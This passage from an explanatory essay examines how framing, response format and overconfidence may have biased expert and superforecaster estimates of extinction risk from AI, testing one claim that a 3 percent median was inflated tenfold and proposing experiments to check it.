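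The experiments on framing and overconfidence in politicians and security officials are more relevant to ministers and legislators, although they did not concern AI. They suggest that a minister would probably respond differently to "a 3 percent chance of extinction" and "a 97 percent chance of survival", or would be too sure of a quick answer about what a rival country's AI can do. They don't show how large either effect would be. A direct test would give legislators the same estimate of AI risk in two wordings and ask them to choose a policy.

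### One claim through every check

Suppose someone dismisses the AI experts' estimate from the tournament with this claim:

> Asking for percentages instead of odds made the experts' median of 3 percent at least ten times too high.

The claim is specific about the bias, the group, the task and the size of the effect. But it combines two ideas: that the format raised the answer, and that the lower answer would have been closer to the truth.

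The only direct experiment on this format tested members of the public. Judges and legislators usually show the same biases as lay people, so some effect is reasonable to expect in AI experts too. The claim depends on a tenfold effect, which is tiny compared with the 750,000-fold effect found in the public. But experts who had already settled on a number could convert it into odds, in which case the format might have little effect on them. A tenfold effect in experts is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

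Higher stakes might not help. No one can pay forecasters for being right about extinction in 2100, so the tournament rewarded them for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting other participants' forecasts. If everyone answers in percentages, forecasters rewarded for predicting each other have no reason to correct for how the format affects their answers.

Experience can't have corrected the estimate either. Human extinction has never happened, and years without a disaster provide little evidence for one small probability over another. The experts have had feedback on AI progress, but accuracy on short-run questions was not correlated with views on long-run risk.

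The experts worked in teams, and the institute reported their median. A median reduces random error but doesn't remove a shift that everyone shares. Discussion could have exposed the shift if half of each team had used odds. Financial markets don't correct it, because interest rates hardly respond to a small chance of extinction and a trader who bets on extinction can't collect if it happens.

The experts' actions might reveal what they believe, but only roughly. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed eightfold. Similarly, an expert may spend her career on AI safety whether she puts that chance at 3 percent or 0.3 percent.

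The public survey covered mainly British and American graduates, and the tournament's experts came disproportionately from one movement. Even sound conclusions about these groups might not apply to AI researchers in China, especially since researchers educated in Asia disagree with those educated in North America about timing.

The first half of the claim is a reasonable suspicion, but the size of the effect is a guess. The second half has no support, because the experiment compared the two formats with each other and didn't check either against the truth. The examples of rare events may have made the odds too low. To find out, researchers could randomly assign AI experts to answer in percentages or odds, show both groups the same examples, and include questions about some rare events whose frequency is known. The format that produced more accurate answers to those questions would be the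 better guide to the rest, though extinction might still be different.

Other biases could have pushed the 3 percent estimate up or down. The officials Friedman studied overrated whichever possibility a question mentioned, which would raise an estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster who neglects the length of the period may assign little more risk to a century than to a decade, which would lower the estimate.

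Overconfidence can make a risk estimate too low or too high. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1 percent and another at 90 percent. Each then admits a 10 percent chance that his whole argument is wrong, in which case he would put the risk at 5 percent. The first should raise his estimate to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59 percent, almost six times as high. The second should lower his to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 5 = 81.5 percent.
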